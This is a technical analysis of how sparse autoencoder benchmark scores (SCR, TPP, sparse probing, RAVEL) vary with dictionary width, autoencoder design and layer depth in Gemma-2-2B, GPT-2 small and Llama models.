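The predictions are all within 0.025 of the measured scores, including at the two budgets where the wider SAE does better. Spreading alone can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between these two SAEs. The close fit at small budgets is expected because the estimate of *r* comes from the same curves, so the rows for 100 and 500 deletions are more informative.

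The fit does not rule out some loss of separability. The highest SCR measured for the 65k SAE is 0.364, against 0.410 for the 16k SAE. But with *r* = 3, the 65k SAE's score would peak at about 150 deletions, and SAEBench may have missed it because it tests no budget between 100 and 500. Scoring the 65k SAE with 150 and 200 deletions would show whether it reaches 0.41.

The TPP scores fit the same explanation with a smaller factor, *r* = 1.6. With this factor, the predicted scores for the 65k SAE are 0.164 with 100 deletions and 0.347 with 500, and the measured scores are 0.157 and 0.345. The smaller SAE still scores higher with 500 deletions, which is consistent with spreading because both curves are still rising at that point and the wider SAE needs more deletions to catch up.

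For the 16k SAE, Neuronpedia lists the two parts of the TPP score separately. Deleting 500 latents lowers the accuracy of the intended class's probe by 0.41 and the accuracy of the other probes by 0.02. Deleting 10 latents lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 0.03. The score is low when few latents are deleted because too little of the concept is removed. The other probes lose almost no accuracy, however many latents are deleted. The same two figures for the 65k SAE would show whether side effects grow with width.

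Sparse probing results are mixed. In Chanin's tables, single-latent accuracy on the original SAEBench version falls from 0.756 at a width of 16k to 0.722 at 65k. With five latents, the gap narrows from 0.034 to 0.019, as expected if the information is spread over more latents. But on a newer version with 113 datasets, both SAEs score 0.763 with one latent. Splitting may therefore affect some concepts much more than others, and the factor of three for gender and sentiment may not apply to other concepts.

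### SAEBench's test with larger budgets

Karvonen and colleagues considered a related explanation, that a fixed number of deletions changes a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To test it, they compared the 16k and 65k SAEs at every budget from 5 to 500. The designs without nesting still did worse at 65k, so they concluded that the fixed budget was not the whole reason and that splitting or absorption was probably making concepts harder to isolate. (The caption that lists ReLU as improving describes this same test, so ReLU seems to be an exception.)

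However, this test gives both SAEs the same number of deletions each time. If the wider SAE needs three times as many, it will do worse at every deletion count below the peak, even if its latents are perfectly clean. A fairer comparison would give the wider SAE more deletions.

Deleting 5 of 16,384 latents or 20 of 65,536 removes the same share of the dictionary, 0.03%. At that share, the wider SAE in the Gemma Scope pair does better in Chanin's results, with an SCR of 0.263 against 0.215 for the 16k SAE. However, comparing at an equal share favors the wider SAE whenever concepts split into fewer than four parts.

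In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also compared TopK SAEs of several widths in a way that avoids the problem. They scored each SAE at whichever budget of 10, 50, 100 or 500 gave it the best result. Smaller SAEs had been clearly better at a small fixed budget and low L0. When each SAE used its best budget, wider SAEs had no clear advantage, and the paper reports no clear disadvantage. This fits spreading better than a large loss of separability.

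The Matryoshka results are consistent with both explanations, because nesting protects general latents such as "female" from splitting and absorption at any dictionary width.

Even if every part is clean, someone who edits latents by hand would have to review 26 of them instead of 10. Splitting may add almost no work for a program that can delete any number of latents.

### Why RAVEL's mask may escape the effect

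Because RAVEL's mask has no size limit, it can include every latent of a split concept, such as separate latents for France, Japan and Brazil. Copying these latents' values from Tokyo to Paris then turns the France latent off and the Japan latent on, while the Brazil latent stays at zero. This works as well as editing a single "country" latent, provided none of the included latents affects the language.

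Finding all the parts may be harder, though. The 65k mask has four times as many entries as the 16k mask but the same 7,000 training examples. A latent for Brazil is active only when an example involves a Brazilian city, so few examples help train its mask entry. Training the masks on more examples would show whether this lowers the scores of wide SAEs.

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, which can raise their RAVEL scores, so a small gain could hide a small loss of separability. The results from 16k to 65k show that the wider SAE supports edits at least as well overall, but not that its latents are equally clean.

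### RAVEL from 16k to a million latents

Vafaii and colleagues scored Gemma Scope SAEs at seven widths, but the L0 values differ from width to width. The table gives estimates at three common L0 values, interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the nearest SAEs:

| Width | L0 = 22 | L0 = 100 | L0 = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| 32k | 0.642 | 0.714 | 0.731 |
| 65k | 0.649 | 0.719 | 0.741 |
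| 131k | 0.648 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| 262k | 0.639 | 0.712 | 0.742 |
| 524k | 0.614 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| 1M | 0.613 | 0.715 | 0.741 |

At an L0 of 100, the score rises by 0.017 up to a width of 65k and then stays within 0.007 of that level. At an L0 of 200, it rises by 0.016 up to 65k, and the later changes are too small to separate from training noise, since there is only one SAE for each combination of width and L0. L0 has a much larger effect than width. Raising it from 22 to 200 adds 0.092 to the score for the 65k SAEs.

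At an L0 of 22, the RAVEL score falls from 0.649 at a width of 65k to 0.613 at 1M, which is more than the 0.025 expected from noise. Worse reconstruction cannot explain the drop, because loss recovered improves with width throughout the series. This is the clearest sign in the RAVEL results that width can make concepts less separable.

A possible reason is that a very wide SAE has enough latents to represent individual cities. With only 22 active latents per token, one latent for "Paris" uses fewer of them than separate latents for "France", "Europe" and "French-speaking". Copying or keeping that latent affects all three attributes together, because a mask cannot divide it. In the extreme case, an SAE with a separate latent for every activation and an L0 of 1, each edit would copy nearly everything or nothing, for a score of about 0.5. At an L0 of 100 or more, the SAE has enough active latents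 to represent the attributes separately as well as the city.

Researchers use very wide SAEs at fairly low L0. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262k and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people looking for features related to a model's behaviour. In the original Gemma Scope, the 262k SAE with an L0 of 36 scored 0.680 on RAVEL and the 65k SAE with an L0 of 38 scored 0.677, so the extra width made no visible difference. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also use a form of Matryoshka training, which may prevent much of the splitting and absorption that come with width.

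### BeFOND and the standard designs at larger widths

The Gemma Scope SAEs all use the JumpReLU design. Vafaii and colleagues also trained other designs at four widths on 50 million tokens each, with three seeds for BeFOND and five for the rest. These are the average RAVEL scores, with the better of two L0 values for BatchTopK and Matryoshka:

| Design | 16k | 65k | 131k | 524k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
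| BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| Iterative baseline with Adam | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.827 |

The standard designs' scores nearly level off as width increases. Matryoshka's score rises by a small but real 0.012, about six standard errors, over a 32-fold increase in width. BatchTopK gains 0.016 from 16k to 65k, but its L0 also doubles from 400 to 800. At a constant L0 of 400, the gain is 0.011. From 65k to 524k, its score changes by 0.003, about one standard error.

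BeFOND, which finds the active latents by repeated adjustment instead of with a trained encoder, gains 0.041 over the same range. Cause and isolation both rise by that amount, so the wider SAEs change the target answer more often and disturb the other answers less. Most of the increase comes between 16k and 65k, and the step from 65k to 131k adds only 0.002.

BeFOND's single latents also improve with width, so its gains do not come only from the mask combining more latents. Its sparse probing accuracy with one latent rises from 0.771 at 16k to 0.789 at 524k, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka each gain about 0.006. At 524k, BeFOND is ahead of Matryoshka by 0.015, a clear lead given the small variation between seeds.

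One likely reason is that BeFOND learns rare concepts faster than the other designs, and a wider dictionary can represent more rare concepts. This should matter most at a width of 524k, where there are only about 95 training tokens per latent. If this explanation is right, the standard designs might catch up with more data.

The Gemma Scope results suggest that more data would help only a little. The 524k SAE with an L0 of 227 scored 0.756, the highest in that series but far below BeFOND's 0.827. The iterative baseline did not benefit from the largest width either, falling to 0.685 at 524k. Its standard deviation between seeds also grew to 0.029, which suggests unstable training.

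Some of BeFOND's 0.011 gain from 131k to 524k could come from changes in settings. At 524k, Vafaii and colleagues gave more weight to the term that keeps latents close to their usual rate of activity, and they changed the size of the adjustment steps. Computing time also limits scaling, because BeFOND takes about eight times as long to train at 524k as at 65k, for a gain of 0.013.

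## How the scores change from layer to layer

In Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs score about 0.72 on RAVEL at layer 12 but about 0.51 at layer 19. By layer 19, the language model has probably copied most facts about a city from the city's name to the end of the prompt, so an edit at the name comes too late to change the answer. The lower score therefore does not show that the SAEs at layer 19 are worse.

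### Why edits lose their effect with depth

Given the prompt "Paris is in the country of", the model collects facts about Paris at the token "Paris" in its early and middle layers. Attention (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) then copies the country from "Paris" to the final token, "of", and the model's answer comes from the activation there.

RAVEL replaces the activation at "Paris" after a chosen layer ℓ, which affects only what later layers copy. As a simple model, let $c_\ell$ be the share of the country information that has reached "of" by layer ℓ. After the edit, "of" gets the remaining share, $1 - c_\ell$, from Tokyo, so the answer becomes "Japan" only if $c_\ell$ is below about one half. A good edit will usually work if 20% of the copying is complete, but at 90% it will usually fail, however well it separates country from language.

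After the last layer, an edit at the "Paris" token cannot affect the answer, so a perfect SAE and a useless one both score about 0.5, the same as making no edit. As the edit moves towards the end of the model, the highest possible score falls towards 0.5 and the difference between the scores of good and bad SAEs shrinks.

Spelling tests show the same effect. In the original absorption test, researchers deleted latents at a word's token and checked whether the model could still name the word's first letter. Karvonen and colleagues note that these deletions no longer affect the result in later layers, after the information has moved to the final token. Their version measures how much each latent contributes to the letter's direction in the activation, and it works at any layer.

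SCR and TPP do not have this problem either, because their probes take the edited activation directly as input. A late-layer SAE could therefore score well on SCR while scoring 0.5 on RAVEL.

A RAVEL score is only meaningful when compared with the score of trained directions at the same layer. Karvonen and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.87 but don't name the layer. They presumably measured it at layer 12, where they trained their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

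### Four autoencoders in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger measured a ceiling for disentanglement scores across the layers of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11. They used DAS to train directions that separate a city's country from its continent. These directions scored about 0.95 in the first seven layers. The score declined after layer 7, which they attribute to the model moving its knowledge away from the city token.

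They compared four SAEs with this ceiling and with masks on the raw activation values, often called neurons. OpenAI's SAE uses TopK, and Joseph Bloom's uses the basic ReLU design. Apollo Research trained the other two "end to end", meaning the reconstruction has to preserve the language model's output. One of them also has to preserve the activations in later layers. The Apollo SAEs exist only for layers 1, 5 and 9.

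The table gives the disentangle scores at layers 1 and 5, with edits to the country first and edits to the continent second:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Neurons | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Bloom SAE | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Apollo SAE, output only | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.40 |
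| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.39 |

The ceiling is the same at both layers, so the SAE scores are directly comparable. Bloom's SAE rises from last to second among the four, while the two Apollo SAEs' scores drop by 0.10 to 0.18. A ranking from one layer may not hold at another, even when the trained directions do equally well at both.

Reconstruction quality explains only part of the change in scores between layers. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations without any edit, Bloom's SAE preserved 56% of the correct answers about countries at layer 1 and 77% at layer 5, and its score rose too. The two Apollo SAEs also preserved more at layer 5 (84% and 83%, up from 67% and 1% at layer 1), but their scores fell.

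The ceiling may be slightly too high. Chaudhary and Geiger randomly split pairs of cities into training and test sets, but with only 40 cities, the test pairs include cities that also appear in the training pairs. The trained directions could have scored 0.95 partly because they were fitted to those particular cities.

They also measured reconstruction at every layer, which gives a second view of the knowledge leaving the city token. The table shows the squared error at the city token and the share of country questions that GPT-2 small still answered correctly:

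| Layer | OpenAI: error | OpenAI: correct | Bloom: error | Bloom: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 96% | 401 | 94% |
| 5 | 644 | 88% | 937 | 77% |
| 7 | 1,219 | 79% | 4,641 | 88% |
| 9 | 2,305 | 91% | 27,878 | 67% |
| 10 | 3,297 | 97% | 532,813 | 23% |
| 11 | 4,834 | 100% | 846,887 | 100% |

At layer 11, Bloom's SAE has by far its largest error, yet the model answers every question correctly because no later layer uses the city token. With OpenAI's SAE, accuracy falls until layer 7 and then recovers, although the error quadruples. Errors are not comparable between layers because activations usually grow with depth, but the recovery in accuracy is consistent with the decline of the trained directions after layer 7.

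Bloom's SAE at layer 10 is an exception. Accuracy drops to 23%, so the last layer must still use some information from the city token. A bad enough replacement can disrupt the answer even after most of the copying is over, so RAVEL scores in late layers can fall below 0.5 if the SAE reconstructs very poorly.

### Average and best layers in MIB

MIB's version of RAVEL avoids part of the depth problem by allowing the edited token to change from layer to layer as the information moves. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried editing the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept whichever scored higher. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama Scope, a similar public collection, for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike SAEBench's version of RAVEL, MIB's adds the reconstruction error back.

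The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B as percentages, with the average over layers first and the best layer's score in parentheses. The first three rows are RAVEL attributes, the next two come from simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and the last is the carry in addition.

| Variable | SAE latents | Neurons | Trained directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 64 (72) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) | 48 (62) |
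| Country | 49 (56) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) | 49 (57) |
| Language | 53 (59) | 54 (58) | 62 (70) | 45 (56) |
| Position of the answer | 51 (65) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Label of the answer | 73 (90) | 84 (99) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Carry | 32 (44) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |

On average over layers, SAE latents score below neurons in every row. The same is true for these variables in Llama-3.1-8B and for a set of school science questions in both models. SAE latents therefore score lower in all 16 comparisons, though a few of the gaps are only one point. For the country variable in Gemma-2-2B, the SAE average of 49% is no better than the score of an edit that does nothing, which is about 50%.

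The choice of layer affects the score about as much as the choice of method. Over the three RAVEL attributes and both models, SAE latents average 56% across layers and 62% at their best layer. Neurons average 59% and 66%, and trained directions 65% and 73%. SAE latents at their best layer therefore score higher than neurons do on average across layers, so comparing the two methods at different layers could easily rank them wrongly.

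A best-layer score can also be high even if the variable isn't separate from other information. For the answer's label, replacing the whole activation scores 100%, because the activation at the last token of the last layer directly determines the next word, so replacing it copies the answer. SAE latents reach only 90%, possibly because the reconstruction error that Mueller and colleagues add back still contains part of the old answer. The average across layers can be misleadingly low, because it includes layers where neither of the two tested tokens holds the variable.

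Layer-by-layer curves would be more informative than either summary, but Mueller and colleagues publish them only for whole activations and trained directions. In Gemma-2-2B, when the source is an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, trained directions for the country become more accurate from the early to the middle layers, where the signal appears at the city's name. When the source is a question about an attribute, trained directions still do well at layers 18 and 19. This is consistent with the low RAVEL scores at layer 19, because MIB can edit the end of the prompt, while SAEBench always edits the entity's name.

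A peak in such a curve can also come from a variable other than the one being tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained directions seemed to capture the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but that result came from pairs of sums in which the carry and the answer's tens digit always changed together. The same method failed completely on random pairs, so Mueller and colleagues think it had captured the tens digit instead.

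### A higher ceiling from the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP competition added no new SAE results to MIB, but it raised the ceiling. One team entered two extensions of DAS. Both put the features through a tanh function, which limits large values, during training, and one of them also adds a small neural network. Arad and colleagues report these scores for RAVEL in Llama-3.1-8B, again with the best layer in parentheses:

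| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with tanh and a network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

At the best layers, the average ceiling rises from 72% to 82%, while SAE latents stay at 62%. If doing nothing scores 50%, SAE latents cover 37% of the distance from there to the ceiling, down from 54%. The SAEs are the same, so the drop comes entirely from the higher ceiling.

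Arad and colleagues caution that methods as flexible as the version with the network might locate almost any variable, including one that the language model does not use. This is less of a worry because the simpler version reaches the same scores without the network, but they still ask for further checks. Neither version has RAVEL results for Gemma-2-2B, so it is unknown whether SAEBench's ceiling of 0.87 would rise too.

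### From layer 12 to layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B

An appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has the clearest comparison between layers on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues trained the same designs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for their BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives the range of RAVEL scores for SAEs whose directions or encoders they kept at or near random values.

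| Layer | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL | RAVEL, partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.400 to 0.728 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.491 to 0.509 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 ± 0.015 | 0.482 to 0.519 |

From layer 12 to layer 19, reconstruction improves and single latents detect concepts better, but the RAVEL score falls by 0.21. This drop is about seven standard errors, so training noise cannot explain it. Within a single layer, however, RAVEL scores tend to rise with reconstruction quality.

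The last column shows the likely cause. The partly random SAEs' scores differ by more than 0.3 at layer 12 but by at most 0.02 at layer 19, even though their explained variance at layer 19 ranges from 0.40 to 0.81. Since the test gives such different SAEs nearly the same score at layer 19, it can barely measure disentanglement there.

An SAE that failed to train provides even stronger evidence for Llama-3-8B. This JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and a classifier that read its latents did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL. Its latents held no usable information about Tokyo, so it could not have transferred Tokyo's country. The cause score must therefore have been close to 0, and the isolation score about 2 × 0.485 = 0.97. The model answered nearly every question correctly even though the SAE had wiped out the city's activation at layer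 16, so its answers evidently no longer depended on that activation.

The result is very different at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Chanin's SAE with random weights scored 0.29, so isolation was at most 0.58. Erasing the city's activation at that depth does serious damage because later layers still use it.

Layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are both about halfway through their models, but there is little for RAVEL to measure at the Llama layer. A rule such as "use the middle layer" is therefore unreliable. Researchers have to measure where each model finishes copying a fact, and that layer may also differ between attributes.

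The missing piece is the score of trained directions at layer 19. Suppose an edit with no effect scores 0.492, like most of the partly random SAEs. If trained directions reached only 0.52 at that layer, the fully trained SAE would cover 71% of the possible range:

$$\frac{0.512 - 0.492}{0.520 - 0.492} \approx 0.71$$

If they reached 0.87, it would cover only 5%. The narrow spread makes the first case more plausible, but without a measured ceiling, the score of 0.512 is not enough to tell how well the SAE separates the attributes.

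These data also include the only RAVEL comparison of designs at a late layer of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU score almost the same at layer 19 (0.512 and 0.511), as they do at layer 12 (0.720 and 0.722). The tie at layer 19 is weak evidence that the two designs are equally good, because a better design could hardly have shown an advantage there.

### Other SAEBench scores at different depths

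Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope SAEs from layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B to see how other scores depend on depth. The scores differed substantially between layers of the same model. Sparse probing scores improved in later layers of both models. Korznikov and colleagues also found that they improved between layers 12 and 19.

SAEBench's unlearning score showed the opposite trend. This test uses an SAE to try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on others, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, the model fails biology questions while its accuracy on other subjects stays above 99%. The scores were best in the earlier layers and close to zero at layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 31 of the larger one, whatever the SAE's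 width.

This could also happen because the model copies facts to the end of the prompt. By layer 19, the final token may already hold the letter of the chosen answer, while the biology latents fire mainly on the words of the question. Setting those latents to negative values would then be too late to change the answer, as it is for a city's name. Karvonen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they note that Farrell and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work.

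For SCR and TPP, they describe only how the scores change with width. They chart the scores for each layer but don't say whether either score rises or falls with depth. Even a clear trend in TPP would be hard to interpret, because each layer has its own probes, which may start from different accuracies.

### How few layers researchers have tested

Nearly all the evidence on design, L0 and width comes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The only other layer in the SAEBench suite is layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues note that their results may not apply to other layers. The RAVEL evidence is even more limited, because SAEBench has ready-made RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B.

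No published RAVEL result shows whether Matryoshka SAEs keep their small lead at layer 5 or layer 15, or whether the best L0 is the same there. The best L0 could be lower at an early layer, which may represent a city mostly as a word with few facts attached, so that an SAE needs fewer active latents to describe it. The ranking could also change, as it did for the four GPT-2 small SAEs between layers 1 and 5, although those SAEs also differ in training data and sparsity.

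Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) add a little evidence about reconstruction in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half of the weights in the main parts of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B and checked whether SAEs for the original models still worked. They measured reconstruction at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, but their main reconstruction results for Gemma-2-2B again come from layer 12.

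Gupte and colleagues also tested three places within each layer: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network that follows it, and the residual stream. When they removed weights from the SAEs as well, the GPT-2 SAEs for the attention and feed-forward outputs degraded less than those for the residual stream. The place within a layer where an SAE reads its activations may therefore matter as well as the layer, but the RAVEL comparisons of SAE designs cover only the residual stream.

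Filling the gap for Gemma-2-2B would take little computing. Gemma Scope already has SAEs for all 26 layers, and at 45 minutes per SAE, RAVEL would take about 20 hours on one consumer graphics card. Trained directions need ten passes over the data instead of two, so computing the ceilings might take another four days.

Another check takes even less compute because it needs no SAE. The experimenter could replace the city's activation with its average, one layer at a time, and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. If the model still answers nearly all of them correctly, it no longer uses the city's activation from that layer onward, and a RAVEL comparison there would reveal little about the SAEs.
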